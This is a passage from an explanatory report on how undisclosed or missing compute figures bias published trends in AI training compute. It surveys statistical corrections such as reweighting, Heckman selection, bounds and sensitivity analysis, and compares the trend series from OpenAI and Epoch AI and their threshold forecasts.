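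For example, suppose developers release 50 open and 50 closed models a year. Over three years, average log compute rises from 22 to 23.8 for the open models and from 23 to 24.8 for the closed ones, so both groups grow by 0.6 a year. All the open models have reported figures, but the number of closed models with figures falls from 40 to 10. The unweighted average of the reported figures therefore rises from 22.44 to 23.97, or 0.51 a year. Weighting each reported closed model by 1.25 in the first year and 5 in the last changes the averages to 22.5 and 24.3, which restores the correct growth of 0.6 a year.

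Reweighting assumes that the reported closed models are typical of closed models from the same year. It also requires every group to have some reported models. None of the closed systems from 2026 in Costa's sample has a compute figure, so that group cannot be reweighted. Nor can reweighting correct for a reporting ceiling, because models above the ceiling are never reported. Even when the method works, the result can depend on very few models, such as the 10 that represent 50 here.

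### Heckman's selection model

A selection model allows reporting to depend on the missing value. Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, treats selection bias as the result of leaving a term out of the regression, and proposes a simple way to estimate that term. For compute, the procedure would have two steps:

1. Using all known models, with and without compute figures, estimate how the chance of reporting depends on recorded characteristics. This gives each model a score z, and the chance that its developer reports is Φ(z).
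2. Regress log compute on date for the reported models, with φ(z)/Φ(z) as an additional variable.

The second regression has this form:

**expected log compute of a reported model = a + b × date + ρσ × φ(z) / Φ(z)**

Here b is the growth rate, σ is the spread of compute around the trend, and ρ is the correlation between the unexplained parts of compute and of reporting. If developers withhold unusually large figures, ρ is negative. The ratio φ/Φ also appears in the truncated-normal formula, because a reporting ceiling is an extreme case of this kind of selection.

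The method needs a list of the models without compute figures, so it can't correct for models that nobody has recorded. It also relies on the assumed normal distributions. In the earlier ceiling example, if the spread of all models had narrowed from 1 to 0.8 by the final year, the same reported averages would imply true growth of 0.49 a year instead of 0.60. The reported models would then have a spread of 0.58 instead of 0.64, a difference too small to detect reliably with a few dozen models.

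The analyst also needs a variable that affects reporting but not compute. Otherwise the correction depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the distributions. Kline and Santos (2013), in *Sensitivity to missing data assumptions*, note that such variables are usually hard to find. A conference's compute checklist is a plausible candidate, since it might lead authors to report more without changing how they train. But it would help only with conference papers, which include few of the largest training runs. Winship and Mare warn that selection models are only as reliable as their assumptions, and recommend presenting results from several methods.

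### Worst-case bounds

An analyst can work out the full range of results that the missing figures would allow, without assuming why they are missing. Horowitz and Manski (1995) show that when some survey answers are missing, a population statistic still has a range of possible values, even without untestable assumptions about those answers. The median is convenient for compute because one enormous unreported model can raise an average without limit but can move the median only slightly.

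Suppose that developers release ten models in each of two years, three years apart:

| | Log compute of the reported models | Unreported models |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 21.0, 21.4, 21.8, 22.0, 22.2, 22.6, 23.0, 23.4 | 2 |
| Three years later | 22.8, 23.2, 23.6, 24.0, 24.4, 24.8 | 4 |

The reported medians are 22.1 and 23.8, which gives growth of 0.57 a year. The median of ten models is halfway between the fifth and sixth. If both unreported models from the first year are smaller than all the others, the fifth and sixth are 21.8 and 22.0, and the median is 21.9. If both are larger than all the others, the median is 22.4. For the later year, the same reasoning gives a median between 23.0 and 24.6.

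Growth is slowest if the first median is at its highest and the second at its lowest, which gives (23.0 − 22.4) / 3 = 0.2 orders of magnitude a year. It is fastest in the opposite case, which gives (24.6 − 21.9) / 3 = 0.9. Median compute therefore grew by a factor of between 1.6 and 8 a year. These bounds require no assumption about the unreported models except their number, but they are too wide for most purposes.

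Under the modest assumption that the unreported models are on the whole at least as large as the reported ones, so that each true median is no lower than the reported one, the range narrows to between 0.47 and 0.83 a year. But if half or more of the models are unreported, the median has no limits either. Among the closed systems in Costa's sample, 70% have no figure. *Partial Identification* gives the general rule that when too much is missing, the bounds become the smallest and largest possible values.

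A lower bound on each year's level is not necessarily a lower bound on growth. When a paper named a processor but not how many were used, Chen and colleagues counted one, as a lower bound on capacity. This applied to about half the papers naming a processor in 2020 but about a seventh in 2025. A trend through these lower bounds would tend to overstate growth, because the early figures are more often too low. Chen and colleagues base their main regressions on papers that gave both the processor and the number used.

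### Sensitivity analysis

Kline and Santos propose a middle course between assuming that values are missing at random and assuming the worst. They use a number k, which can be read as the largest share of the missing values that the reported ones may fail to represent. At k = 0, the missing values resemble the reported ones. At k = 1, they could be anything, as in the worst-case bounds. Applying this reading to the twenty models above, and interpolating between the reported values, gives:

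| Share of unreported models that may be unlike the reported ones (k) | Slowest growth per year | Fastest growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

An analyst can then ask how large k must be before a conclusion fails. The claim that compute grew at least 2.5 times a year (0.4 in log10 units) holds until k reaches about 0.6. Readers can accept the claim if they think most unreported models resemble the reported ones, and reject it otherwise. These ranges account only for the missing figures, not for the sampling error of such a small dataset.

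Kumar and Manning use a simpler sensitivity analysis to account for small models missing from the database. Their main forecast assigns about 90% of training compute to models within a factor of ten of the year's largest. They also run versions that give smaller models a larger share, and in one illustrative case the largest group's share falls to 68%. They had no data showing how large the adjustment should be. They suggest that the full 90% interval of the main forecast also gives some protection against this bias, but the width of that interval reflects other uncertainties, not the number of missing models.

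Sensitivity analysis shows which assumptions matter, but we need outside data to learn which are true. For wages, Kline and Santos compared a 1973 US survey with tax records, which included the earnings of people who had not given a valid answer. Even among people with similar recorded characteristics, those with very high and very low earnings were the most likely to be missing, so the answers were not missing at random. The documentation that European regulators can request from developers would allow a similar comparison for compute.

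## How have published compute trends dealt with the missing models?

Researchers who publish compute trends usually leave out the models whose compute they cannot estimate. They choose a set of notable models, estimate compute where the sources give enough detail, and fit a line. None of the main series corrects that line for the missing models. Published doubling times for recent decades range from 3.4 months to more than two years, mostly because the series cover different periods and select models differently.

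### The first series

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, an increase of more than 300,000-fold. OpenAI chose results that were fairly well known, "used a lot of compute for their time" and had enough published information to estimate their compute. The last condition excluded models with missing data. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* counts 15 systems in the resulting trend.

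OpenAI counted operations where it could and otherwise estimated compute from processor time, usually assuming 33% utilization. It also checked most of its figures with the papers' authors, who can supply information that no formula can, although some were not free to share the details. It aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of 2 to 3.

In 2019, OpenAI extended the series back to 1959 and found that compute had doubled about every two years until 2012. Many of the older papers give few details about their equipment, so OpenAI estimated their compute only to the nearest order of magnitude. That is good enough over such a long period, because a tenfold error at one end of the 53 years would still leave the doubling time between 21 and 27 months.

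Lyzhov (2021), in *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, added newer models to OpenAI's chart and argued that the trend had ended at about the time OpenAI published it. The compute used in the largest training run less than doubled between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. Returning to the trend line would have taken an experiment about 100 times larger than GPT-3, costing $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* summarizes Lyzhov's result as a doubling time of more than two years from 2018 to 2020. GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from 2017.

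This comparison depends heavily on AlphaGo Zero, whose training compute was exceptionally large for its time. After such an outlier, years can pass without a new record even as the compute used for other models keeps growing. For models that set compute records from 2016 to 2022, *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* finds a doubling time of 7.5 months without AlphaGo Zero and its sibling AlphaGo Master. With them, the doubling time is 8.5 months according to the paper's table and a year according to its text. Removing the two systems raises the number of record-setters from seven to nine, because later models no longer have to exceed their compute.

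### Three eras and a movable boundary

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* used a broader rule, including models that had more than 1,000 citations, were historically important, made an important advance on the state of the art, or were deployed in a notable setting. It selected models from 2020 onwards subjectively, because they had had little time to collect citations. Compute doubled every 21 months before 2010, and every 5.6 months (95% interval 5.0 to 6.2) across the 98 models from 2010 to 2022. *Transformative AI and Compute* had found a similar doubling time of 6.2 months for 45 systems from 2012 to mid-2021.

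The three-eras study allowed for errors in its compute estimates by multiplying each one by a random number between ½ and 2 and refitting the line, repeating this 1,000 times. This widens the interval to reflect errors in the estimates, but doesn't account for models that have no estimate.

The broader rule does not explain why the larger dataset shows slower growth than OpenAI's. For the years that OpenAI covered, the larger dataset has 31 models and a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's 3.4. From December 2017 to February 2022, the doubling time is 4.5 months. Both are shorter than the 5.7 months for the two periods together because the two fitted lines do not meet. The first ends at about 10²¹ FLOP, and the second starts twenty times lower, at about 5 × 10¹⁹. This is probably because AlphaGo and its successors pull up the end of the first line, while the second period includes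 many more ordinary models. A researcher with data from only one of these periods would have overestimated growth over the decade.

The study also identifies a separate group of large-scale models, starting with AlphaGo in late 2015, whose compute grew more slowly. Its authors first picked these models by eye and then looked for a cut-off that would reproduce their choice. The cut-off is the number of standard deviations by which a model's log compute exceeds the average for models of about the same date. They tested three values on data from 2016 to 2022:

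| Cut-off (standard deviations) | Large-scale models | Their doubling time, months (95% interval) | Doubling time of the other models, months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 20 | 10.3 (7.6 to 21.9) | 6.0 |
| 0.60 | 26 | 10.7 (7.8 to 19.5) | 6.0 |
| 0.54 | 32 | 11.6 (8.3 to 22.1) | 6.7 |

Moving the cut-off changes the large-scale doubling time by only 1.3 months, much less than the width of the intervals. But this test only moves known models between the groups, so it cannot show how undisclosed models would affect the trend. The paper does list undisclosed large models as a possible reason for the slower growth, along with chip shortages, engineering difficulties and limited budgets.

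They also consider missing small models. Adding these models to the dataset would leave the slope unchanged if they were spread evenly across the years, but obscure papers from decades ago are harder to find than recent ones, so the additions would probably be uneven.

### Why parameter counts give a different trend

Parameter counts have fewer gaps than compute figures, so they could substitute for them. Epoch AI's 2021 study *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning* collected parameter counts for 139 systems. It estimated by eye that model size doubled every 18 to 24 months from 2000 until some time between 2016 and 2018. The sample has its own reporting bias because the researchers tended to include papers whose parameter counts were easy to find, especially those testing how large a model could be.

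Compute grew much faster over part of that period. For 2010 to 2016, *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* gives a doubling time of 5.3 months, based on 20 models. The table shows what a researcher would have found for those six years by converting size into compute:

| Method | Growth in compute over six years |
|---|---|
| Compute in proportion to size | 8- to 16-fold |
| Compute in proportion to the square of size | 64- to 256-fold |
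| Direct estimates of compute | About 12,000-fold |

The second row assumes that developers increase training data in proportion to model size. Even so, the result is at least 48 times too low. The direct estimate has a wide interval, but even its slowest rate, a doubling every 8.5 months, gives about 350-fold growth.

Parameter counts miss much of the growth in compute because developers can use more compute without adding parameters, for example by training for longer. Game-playing systems are the clearest example. They had fewer parameters than image networks in the 2021 study, yet AlphaGo Zero used more compute than any other 2017 system in the three-eras dataset.

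After 2018, models' parameter counts grew about as fast as their training compute. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap*, studied 238 models and found that parameter counts doubled every 39 months from 1952 to 2018 and about every 4 months from 2018 to 2022. Compute doubled about every 4.5 months in the later period, so estimating it in proportion to parameter count would have given nearly the right growth rate. Estimating it from the square of parameter count would have greatly overstated that rate.

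A chart of model sizes would also have shown the acceleration starting in 2018, whereas earlier work on training compute had found a similar increase in 2015. Villalobos and colleagues suggest that the dates differ because of the rise of language models, which have many parameters for the compute they use. Two early mixture-of-experts models, Switch and GShard, were so large that they made the biggest language models appear to shrink in later years. Without those two, the size of the biggest language models stayed flat.

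Villalobos and colleagues also found few models with between 20 and 70 billion parameters and considered whether their inclusion rules had created the gap. They recorded only the largest model from each paper, which left out a 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM, and they excluded a 52-billion-parameter model from Anthropic because it did not meet their criteria. They judged that these omissions did not explain the gap, because few papers' largest models were in that range.

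### Epoch AI's current series

Epoch AI's database grew out of the three-eras study and is now the main source for compute trends. Under the criteria in Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model counts as notable if it meets any one of these conditions:

- more than 5,000 citations
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater
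- more than a million monthly users
- state-of-the-art performance, normally on a recognized benchmark
- comparable historical significance
- comparable notability in the judgement of Epoch AI's staff

The rules have changed over time, and some of the documentation is out of date. The database's general description still gives the older threshold of 1,000 citations. "Frontier" models are those with the most compute when they were released, but Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) counts the top ten, while its *Records*, which documents the database's fields, counts the top five. This difference probably matters little for growth rates, since Epoch AI found no statistically significant difference between the slopes for the top 5, 10 and 15.

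In November 2026, the database had compute figures for 1,429 of its 3,731 models (38%) and parameter counts for 2,377 (64%). At least 948 models therefore had a parameter count but no compute figure. Thompson and colleagues converted parameter counts to compute estimates for models like these in 2020. Epoch AI's estimation rules don't include a conversion from parameter count alone, so a model with no other useful information has no compute figure.

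For closed models, Epoch AI sometimes estimates compute from second-hand reports or benchmark scores, and its charts mark the most speculative values with a question mark. Models without an estimate do not appear on the compute chart. Epoch AI describes its database's coverage as best for language and vision models since 2018 and "quite sparse" before 2010. Prominent releases usually enter the database within days, but lesser-known ones can take months.

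Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. A separate overview gives a 90% interval of four- to sixfold. An earlier estimate, from May 2024, was 4.1-fold a year since 2010 for all notable models, not just those at the frontier, with a 90% interval of 3.7 to 4.6.

The next table compares the main series, with Epoch AI's yearly growth rates converted to doubling times. The intervals are 95% for the three-eras study and 90% for Epoch AI.

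| Series | Models included | Treatment of gaps | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | Well-known results with high compute for their time | Left out | 2012–2018 | 3.4 months |
| OpenAI, 2019 addendum | Older headline results | Rough estimates | 1959–2012 | About 2 years |
| Lyzhov, 2021 | Largest known training runs | Undisclosed runs absent | 2018–2020 | Over 2 years |
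| *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, 2022 | Notable models | Left out | 2010–2022 | 5.6 months (5.0 to 6.2) |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Notable models | Rough estimates for some closed models, others left out | 2010–2024 | 5.9 months (5.5 to 6.4) |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Frontier language models | As above | Since 2020 | 5.2 months (4.6 to 6.0) |

### Forecasting how many models will pass a threshold

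Regulators who set compute thresholds need to know how many models will exceed them, which is harder to forecast than the compute of the largest model. Kumar and Manning projected total training compute and divided it among models of different sizes. They forecast that by the end of 2028, between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10²⁵ FLOP and between 45 and 148 will have passed 10²⁶ (90% intervals). To adjust for missing small models, they tested giving small models a larger share of total compute.

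Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) takes a different route:

1. Forecast the compute of each year's largest training run from investment, chip performance per dollar and the length of the run.
2. Forecast the number of notable models released that year.
3. Spread those models below the largest one, following the pattern from 2010 to 2024 with an adjustment for how many come close to the top.
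4. Count the models above the threshold.

The median forecast is about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. The 2030 figure is 61 in the conservative scenario and 528 in the aggressive one. The forecast counts only new training runs, so DeepSeek-V3 and R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built on V3, count as one model.

Epoch AI does not correct these numbers for models that don't meet its notability criteria, but it indicates how many there may be. In 2025 it knew of at least 324 models that had probably passed 10²³ FLOP. Only 156 of them were notable, and 84 of those had a specific compute estimate. The true count of models well below the frontier could therefore be four or more times the forecast.

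Epoch AI argues that notable models without a compute figure make little difference. In 2023, 44 of the 70 notable base models had known compute. Since 2010, the total had grown by 12% a year and the number with known compute by 18%. If both trends continued, 140 of 155 models would have known compute in 2030, and the share without it would fall from 37% to about 10%.

However, this assumes that reporting will improve. The share of notable models with known compute would rise from 63% in 2023 to 90% in 2030, and by 2032 the projected number with known compute would exceed the projected total. But the number with known compute has fallen slightly since 2021. Epoch AI attributes this decline mostly to incomplete data, because small models need time to gather citations or users and leading developers now publish fewer details. Its aggressive scenario treats the whole decline as a reporting lag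 and uses the faster growth rate from 2010 to 2021.

### Long trends and recent changes of slope

Errors in individual figures matter less when a trend covers many orders of magnitude. AlexNet took about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2012. Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶. That is an increase of nine orders of magnitude in 12.8 years, or about fivefold a year. The table shows how errors would change this rate, and what the same errors would do over two years:

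| Error | Measured growth per year over 12.8 years | Measured growth per year over two years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1-fold | 5.1-fold |
| Both figures wrong by a factor of 3, in opposite directions | 4.3- to 6.0-fold | 1.7- to 15-fold |
| Later figure ten times too low because the largest model is undisclosed | 4.2-fold | 1.6-fold |

Errors in individual figures have less effect on a line fitted to many models, since independent errors partly cancel. Leaving out undisclosed models is a more serious problem because the omissions can all bias the trend in the same direction.

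The long-term growth estimate also stayed at about fourfold a year as Epoch AI tripled its number of compute estimates between 2022 and 2024. This is weaker confirmation than two independent datasets would give, because the newer dataset contains the older one and both use estimation methods that go back to OpenAI. None of the series can include undisclosed training runs.

Estimates for recent years are much less certain. For February 2022 to May 2024, Epoch AI found that training compute grew 4.4-fold a year, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 11.8. The low end means doubling about every 20 months, close to the rate before deep learning, and the high end means doubling every 3.4 months, the rate OpenAI reported in 2018. The data were therefore consistent with either a sharp slowdown or a sharp acceleration.

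Choosing a turning point after seeing the data adds to the risk that it isn't real. In a comparison of Chinese and other developers, Epoch AI fitted a line with one bend and chose the date for the bend that best matched the data. This method finds a best date even when the bend is only noise. If the bend falls near the end of the series, missing reports may have caused it.

The debate over whether scaling has stalled returned in 2025. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how the disappointing reception of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 reinforced doubts about larger training runs. In September 2026, Epoch AI's overview still listed Grok 4, released 14 months earlier, as the largest known run. At fivefold growth a year, the record should have risen about 6.5-fold in that time. As in Lyzhov's analysis, such a long-standing record could mean that growth has slowed. But Costa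 found no public compute figure for any of the closed 2026 systems in his sample, so larger runs may be missing from the data.

Other evidence does not settle the matter. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* notes that the computing power behind frontier training runs cannot grow faster than the world's total supply indefinitely. According to Epoch AI's dashboard, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Spending at leading developers has risen faster, growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. But those budgets also pay for research and for serving users, so they do not show how much went into any one training run.

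Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of the total computing capacity of five leading developers. These could help set an upper limit on the size of an undisclosed training run, but they cannot show whether one took place.
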